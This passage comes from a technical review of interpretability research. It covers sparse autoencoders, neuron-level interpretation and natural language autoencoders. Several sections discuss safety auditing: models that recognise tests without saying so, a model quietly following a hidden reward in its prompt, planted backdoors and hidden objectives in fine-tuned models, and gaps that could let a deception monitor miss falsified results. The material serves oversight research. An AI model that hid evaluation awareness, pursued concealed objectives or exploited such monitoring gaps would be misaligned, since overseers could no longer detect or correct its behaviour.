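Another experiment used artificial activations, so the true directions were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features, all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The simulation left out some of the ways real concepts occur together, but the result agrees with the finding from Claude 3 Sonnet that rare concepts often lack a feature. It also shows that you can't tell how many features are missing from how well an SAE reconstructs activations.

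### Training again with a different seed

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed should make little difference to them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

Two dictionaries may contain the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose paired features across dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share of features that met this test was 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M and 30% in dictionaries of 131,072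 features for Llama 3.1 8B.

Many of the features without a close match in the other dictionary were readable too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A single training run therefore misses readable features that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which counts against the hope that larger dictionaries will converge on a complete list. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did.

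*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* looks more closely at the features that do not reappear across training runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

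Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. However, a feature with little effect on average could still have a large effect on the few tokens where it is active.

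The individual directions of the unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to divide that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that returned most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Developers could use this approach to get more reliable features, but they would have to train several SAEs for each layer.

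### When training has only one answer

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study when different training runs must produce matching features. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent runs with unlimited data would produce nearly the same feature directions, and nearly the same feature strengths for each activation, ignoring the order and sign of the features.

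Agreement on directions does not guarantee agreement on strengths. The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain how an SAE works had three directions that add up to zero, so strengths of (0, 2, 0) and (1, 3, 1) give the same activation. Two SAEs could share this dictionary and still disagree about which features are active. To rule this out, Nelson and colleagues use a condition from signal processing:

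(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here z is a list of strengths, D holds the directions and δ is a small number. The condition requires different lists of strengths to give clearly different activations. In the example, the two lists differ by z = (1, 1, 1). Then ‖z‖² is 3 but ‖Dz‖² is 0, so the condition fails. Checking every combination of features in a large dictionary would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations drawn from patterns of activity that actually occur.

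They also let strengths be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for opposite directions. Their modified SAEs were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and had lower reconstruction error. Stability is necessary for finding the model's own units but not sufficient, because two runs can learn the same wrong features. Naihin and Stambler found features that respond to an activation's length, which the model mostly discards, and such features might well appear in every run.

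### Concepts that form curves

Runs may also disagree because some concepts form curved shapes, called manifolds, rather than single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined concepts whose values change gradually. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week lie around a loop, and those for ages, temperatures and colors form other curved shapes. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the center of the "Wednesday" group to the center of the "Thursday" group, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

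A circle shows why such shapes cause trouble for an SAE. Four features that point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, with at most two features active. Rotating all four by 30 degrees, or any other angle, gives a set that works just as well. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, no set is better than another, and the random seed may determine which one the SAE learns.

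An SAE can also use more features, each covering a short stretch of the curve, such as a single day. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix these two solutions, with some features covering narrow stretches and others overlapping widely. Someone reading the features one at a time would probably miss the loop. The researchers searched for such shapes without labels by looking for groups of features that were active together more or less often than chance would predict.

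Curves might also explain why steering so often has side effects. Adding more of one feature pushes the activation straight off the curve, into a region the model rarely uses, instead of moving it along the curve to a neighboring value. However, the evidence comes from concepts such as dates and temperatures, and it does not show whether deception or evaluation awareness forms a curve.

### Features with gaps

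A feature that returns in every run can still have a misleading label. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed how absorption causes this. They studied first letters because the correct letter is known for every token. The earlier example, in which a feature for "short" replaces the one for words that start with S, comes from one of their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

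The researchers confirmed that the "short" feature had taken over the information about spelling. Switching it off made the model much less able to name the first letter. They then removed the part of the feature's direction that matched a linear probe for S, and switching off what remained had no significant effect.

A short calculation shows why training favors this arrangement. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The concept c never occurs without p. For any δ between 0 and 1, the SAE can use

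directions: p and c + δp

encoder rows: p − δc and c

On the activation p + c, the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is inactive. The second direction is longer than 1 when δ is above 0, and some SAEs account for this by multiplying its strength by its length. The total still falls from 2 to about 1.4 as δ rises from 0 to 1, so training still favors absorption.

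Absorption can happen even when the two concepts don't always occur together. In a simulation where c occurred with p 95% of the time, the general feature's strength fell from 1 to 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption is especially dangerous in a safety monitor. If a dictionary has one feature for deception in general and another for falsified test results, the general feature might not activate when a model falsifies results. An auditor who checked only the passages where the general feature activates most strongly would miss this gap.

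### No dictionary size gives the basic units

Researchers have hoped that a sufficiently large dictionary would contain the model's basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its units cannot be divided further. They tested for completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight GPT-2 Small SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

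To test completeness, researchers moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked; if it got worse, the feature usually repeated something already there. The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller SAE's error came partly from missing information, not just from describing the same information less precisely.

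Researchers tested whether features were atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four directions from a much smaller set. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. These parts resembled the features of an SAE with a few thousand features. Combined features like the Einstein one are expected, because the sparsity penalty can favor a single feature for "the" in physics over separate features for "the" and physics.

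Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give canonical units, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain features that are combinations of others. Their evidence for the first problem is stronger than for the second. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts it found leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. A model might also represent Einstein as a single concept, with a direction close to those for science and Germany. Splitting that direction into parts would not show that the model also splits it. The study covered only two small models, with dictionaries far smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

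### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers sometimes call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reproduce "dark matter". In Leask and colleagues' experiments, making the dictionary 128 times as large reduced the squared error only from 2.72 to 1.14. Capturing some of the remaining error may take more features. But Chanin and colleagues cite research by Engels and colleagues suggesting that some of the error doesn't break down into directions, in which case a larger dictionary might never capture that part.

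The error matters for safety because Smith and colleagues' probes had shown that it contains information about harmful intent. The usual measurements could also miss a serious omission. If a dangerous concept is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those tokens, leaving it out would lower the variance explained by about one part in a million.

Averages can hide common failures too. Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE explained as much variance overall as their new design, but the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors.

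The damage looks larger in terms of training compute, the measure that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4. Prediction loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss can undo a great deal of training. Suppose the loss is proportional to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. When Google DeepMind's SAE raised GPT-2 XL's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, this would have been equivalent to dividing the compute by

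(3.06 / 2.88)²⁰ ≈ 3.4

That SAE recovered about 97.5% of the loss on the usual scale, but by this estimate it would have wiped out the benefit of about 70% of the training compute. The comparison does not show which abilities the reconstruction leaves out. They may include some that only the newest models have, and safety researchers worry most about those.

### When a useful description is enough

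Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these results. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" instead of a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is reasonable because both sets of four features for the circle describe it correctly.

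This reply works well when researchers use features to suggest an explanation and then check it by other means. In the auditing game, a feature led the winning team to documents about reward models, and the documents provided the answer whether or not the feature was one of the model's own units. The same applies to an unusual feature in a transcript if researchers test its effect by steering, or to a monitor tested on labeled examples. The check can expose a poor feature, though researchers may have wasted time on it.

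For model diffing, the reply holds if researchers use the same dictionary for both versions of the model, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. If they instead trained a separate SAE on each version and matched the features afterwards, more than half of the features might seem to have changed even if the model had not.

The reply does not help when the evidence is a feature's absence, as when Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had found a leaked answer by accident. Even if the dictionary had a feature for the relevant intention, a more specific feature might have been active in its place, or the intention might have been in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A claim that a model lacks a particular dangerous feature has the same weakness. Combining several dictionaries would only partly fix this. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the same layer, about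 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

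## The claim that neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to SAEs because they had given up on reading neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". But neurons avoid several faults that later tests found in SAE dictionaries. They don't depend on the seed of an SAE's training run, and together they account for everything an MLP does, with no reconstruction error. In 2026, three groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

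### Where to measure a neuron

Some of the evidence against neurons came from comparisons that did not measure them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on circuits compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP's output, not with the neurons themselves. Each entry mixes contributions from all the neurons and, like a single entry of the residual stream, has no special meaning.

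They tested the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher logit than "has". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the two logits, kept the highest-ranked ones, and held all the others at their average values. If G is the gap in the intact model, G₀ the gap with every neuron held at its average, and G₁ the gap with only the chosen neurons free to vary, then

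faithfulness = (G₁ − G₀) / (G − G₀)

A faithfulness of 1 means the chosen neurons are enough to produce the whole effect. In the reverse test, the researchers held only the chosen neurons at their averages and checked whether the effect disappeared. A set of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests.

With a standard ranking method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of output entries, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. A better ranking method closed the gap with SAE features. Arora and colleagues also repeated the study of two-step reasoning about state capitals. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

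Each of the 200 neurons could still have several meanings, so a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. The agreement test also used only four simple kinds of sentence. The correction doesn't explain the low ratings that Bricken and colleagues gave in 2023, because those ratings were of the neurons themselves.

### Cars, cats and recursive generalization

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata makes a broader argument, which he calls a working hypothesis. He helped find some of the early evidence that he now disputes. One famous example is the Inception v1 neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview with him, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

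A second example came from work that Cammarata and Olah did in 2019. A car detector seemed to pass its signal into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" in a combination that later neurons could read. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones, which can lead to others in turn. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

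The two explanations predict different things about small networks. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, concepts shared space if they rarely occurred together, whether or not they were related. If Cammarata is right, small networks should instead have neurons for broader categories, and he saw this when he trained versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has neurons for many kinds of car.

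These networks had the same size and training data as the original but a better design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were readable, but he found 99–100% of the neurons in the new networks' last layer easy to interpret. He concludes that the original network's confusing neurons came from ordinary flaws in how it learned.

The argument depends on which things count as related. With enough effort, a person can find a link between almost any two subjects, so each proposed link needs its own test. If the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape, it should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

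Even if he is right about these examples, superposition could still occur. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, whose directions are at right angles to each other but halfway between the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each concept its own. So polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and explaining them another way doesn't rule it out.

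### What counts as one job

Cammarata also reports preliminary results for Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

The word "pole" reflects a change in how developers build MLPs. With ReLU, a neuron's value is never negative. In most current models, the value is a product of two scores:

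value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the MLP's input, and g and u are the neuron's learned weights. The first factor works as a gate, because SiLU is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2, the value is about 7.9. If u · x is −2 instead, the value is about −7.9. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed and the value is close to zero. The neuron adds its value times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so a negative value pushes the stream in the opposite direction. The two poles are the neuron's positive and negative values.

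Counting poles gives a more favorable estimate than counting neurons would, because a neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main function each. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main function, both poles would meet that standard in only 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could have two unrelated functions.

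The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so lowering the threshold gives it several related jobs instead of one. Cammarata says that lower thresholds mostly add related jobs like these. About 97% of the neurons he has examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations, but he notes that these samples were small. He offers the figures as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron than how many do.

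### Goodfire's measurements

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic tests of the idea in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. They describe the effect as modest. By the rule of thumb used earlier for GPT-2 XL, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), it would be like dividing the training compute by

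1.029²⁰ ≈ 1.8

so the weak values are not just noise.

For each neuron, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons drove it and how its output affected later ones, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

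Finally, agents built on language models ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's subject. Even a description as broad as "US states" would probably pass it for the Colorado neuron.

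A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions also helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

### Reading a neuron by its output

Later that month, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program and a colleague at Anthropic published a two-part study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers should look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it.

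One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

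They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented ideas related to the fact.

The output shows what a neuron does for the model, but safety monitoring often requires knowing what the model has detected. If the "John" neuron is active, an observer still can't tell from its value whether the subject is the Bible or breaking into accounts. This is the original difficulty with polysemantic neurons.

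In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how useful neurons are for safety work on models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and the words they promoted. Neither the neurons nor the search needed labeled examples.

| Task | Result with neurons |
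|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples |
| Steering | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing | Helped to find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models |

The detection result resembles the earlier ones for SAEs, which also lost to labeled probes, but here nobody had to train a dictionary first.

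For the audits, the researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The fine-tuned models had planted backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits picked up from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, which fits OpenAI's idea that training on bad advice strengthens characters already present in the model. Neurons are convenient for model diffing because each one stays in the same position in the network, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a dictionary has learned the right concept.

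Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them, and examining the neurons helped show how. A developer who judged these models only by their wrong answers would have overestimated their safety.

### Why the ratings were so low in 2023

The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' study scored 0 out of 14. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Three differences could explain much of the contrast with the 2026 results.

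The model in Bricken and colleagues' study had one layer and 512 neurons. Its neurons could not use the outputs of earlier neurons, and there were few of them for the range of subjects in the training text. One neuron responded to both citations and Korean text, which are hard to describe as variations on a single idea. But the model's small size is probably not the only reason its neurons were hard to interpret. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, Templeton and colleagues still found that automatic explanations predicted the activity of features better than that of neurons.

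The tools have also improved. In 2023, one person read passages, and Claude 2 wrote explanations from a fixed set of examples. Agents can now test a guess, revise it and trace a neuron's connections. A poor tool can make a neuron seem harder to read than it is. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, it was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata's tool missed this because it used only earlier text. The 2023 ratings did not miss this kind of information entirely, because they took account of the words a neuron promoted.

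The treatment of weak activations may matter just as much. The 2023 rater had to explain passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at their extremes, roughly the top and bottom 3% of their values, and their descriptions work best there. Focusing on the extremes is reasonable, but SAE features would benefit from the same choice. The Arabic script feature, for instance, was much more accurate when strongly active. In 2023, features had a median score of 12 without that advantage, so a fair comparison would have to rate neurons and features under the same rules in a current model.

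### Larger models, other models and unusual text

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether Goodfire's result about weak neurons holds more widely. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. These are the results for dense models, which have no router:

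| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also left out one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but the study did not check this in the model Goodfire used.

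The count of 286,000 neurons is consistent with the circuit of about 200 for subject-verb agreement, because a model needs the larger number to make nearly all of its predictions properly, while the smaller number matters for a single choice between two words. An auditor who knows which behavior to explain can work with the short list, but an auditor looking for anything suspicious can't easily narrow down the long one.

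testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the results come from. Neurons might be easy to read on ordinary text and hard to read on jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about such unfamiliar situations. The post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior any better than simply reading the prompt does.

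It also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone may not be an obstacle. But none of these studies examined Claude's neurons, which only Anthropic and a few others could do.

Other researchers doubt that the finding changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Goodfire, an Anthropic-backed startup, also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because its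 technology is for explaining why models behave as they do. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying it.

### What would remain of the case for SAEs

If most neurons are readable, researchers can begin studying an MLP without a dictionary and avoid many of the faults of transcoders. Studying neurons could also lead them to explanations nobody had thought of, a benefit that had been one of the better arguments for SAEs.

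The residual stream would still need another method of interpretation, because it has no neurons. It carries the outputs of both attention and the MLPs, and Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 are applied to it directly. It also has too few dimensions to keep the neurons' contributions separate. Even in the one-layer model, 512 neurons wrote to a stream of 128 dimensions, so their output vectors could not all be at right angles. The MLP neurons could therefore be readable even if concepts overlap in the stream.

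SAEs also give shorter descriptions than neurons do. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 features per token across the whole model, which a person could read through, compared with 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since the models differ and the transcoder left a large error.

Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. No single neuron in the one-layer model would have revealed the model's direction for Arabic script. Someone reading Mythos Preview one neuron at a time might similarly miss its grader awareness, for which Anthropic found no SAE feature.

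## Reading activations as words: natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

Someone has to work out what each SAE feature or neuron means. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods whose output is already in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. Anthropic developed the NLA from the activation verbalizer it had used on Mythos Preview.

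### Two models and a description

Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and computes an activation from it. If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

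‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, much like an SAE's decoder. The verbalizer can't learn this way because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. It uses reinforcement learning instead, with higher rewards for lower reconstruction error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could end up using a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off at some token and lists what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the NLA explains 30–40%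 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises the figure to 60–80%, with a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier style.

The researchers checked whether the descriptions relied on a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

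| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed form of an activation | Strengths of a few features from a fixed dictionary | A few hundred tokens of free text |
| Who interprets it | A person or language model, from passages that activate each feature | The verbalizer |
| Cost of reading one activation | Mainly one matrix multiplication | Generating hundreds of tokens |
| Main risk | Missing or mislabeled features | Plausible but invented details |

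Training an NLA is less of an obstacle than using one. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 580 chip-hours. That is well below the 3,800 hours that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for a transcoder on a smaller Gemma model, although the transcoder would cover every layer rather than just one. But describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, and they could not run an NLA on every token that a model produces in training. An SAE or a linear probe might use little enough compute for that.

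### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

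Researchers can catch these errors by looking at the passage, but they can't check statements about the model's intentions this way, and those statements matter most in an audit. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder is much simpler and has less capacity to do this.

SAE features provide a partial check on the descriptions. When the researchers compared descriptions with the features active on the same tokens, they generally found strong agreement. But the descriptions were often more specific than the features, so the comparison mostly supports the descriptions' themes. For example, a feature for deception could support a statement that the model is misleading someone, but not one about whom or why.

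Editing a description provides a more direct test. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions for Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, as expected from the earlier study of Haiku's rhymes. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference:

R(edited description) − R(original description)

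The steering worked about half the time, with the model ending its line in "mouse" or "house". But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering direction might simply have promoted that word.

Another experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd or even numbers, so this is better evidence that the descriptions had captured something the model used. The behavior was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

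### An audit of Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other.

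This suggested that the model had learned to look for hints of a user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. These examples confirm the explanation without relying on the NLA. An activation oracle could also have reported that the model thought the user was Russian, but someone would first have had to think of asking, and the question might have prompted the answer.

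The NLA also helped investigate the faulty tool that returned 492 instead of 491. Its descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance, and the researchers checked this with the attribution graph, which is made of SAE features. They recommend using the NLA first to suggest explanations, then slower methods to test them.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognized a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and a language model judged whether the NLA's description of each token's activation referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did.

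By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing software bugs, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai. In Claude Code, 2 of 50 sessions showed awareness, both of them about designing evaluations.

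The 26% should not be read as how strongly or how often the model believed it was in a test. If descriptions mentioned a test independently on a fraction p of tokens, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This reaches 26% when p is only about 0.6%, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise it to 45%. The comparison with ordinary use is more informative because both were judged by the same rule.

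Two other experiments supported the measure. Steering Opus 4.6 toward awareness of tests raised the NLA's figure on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the figure. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the figure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote that it was being tested. The 50 sampled tokens seldom included that statement, but the descriptions didn't mention a test even on tokens right next to it. Some detections are also ambiguous. One description counted as showing awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar benchmark's format without concluding that it is being evaluated, and the verbalizer could have supplied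 the name from its own knowledge of the benchmark.

### Finding the planted objective without its training data

In the auditing game with the altered version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, agents that had an NLA but no access to the training data identified the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with an SAE. Successful runs usually began with an odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. The agent then read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, some of which called the behavior a known reward model bias.

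The comparison with the SAE slightly favored the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on generic text, but the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained information about the fictitious Oxford study. The verbalizer may have decoded the link to reward models from the activation, or it may have detected only chocolate in an omelette and supplied the link from its own weights. The result helps an auditor in either case, but only the first case would show that the altered model's activations represented reward models as it wrote the recipe.

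The layer also mattered. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use. The NLA also helped agents find the common cause but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

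### The Jacobian lens

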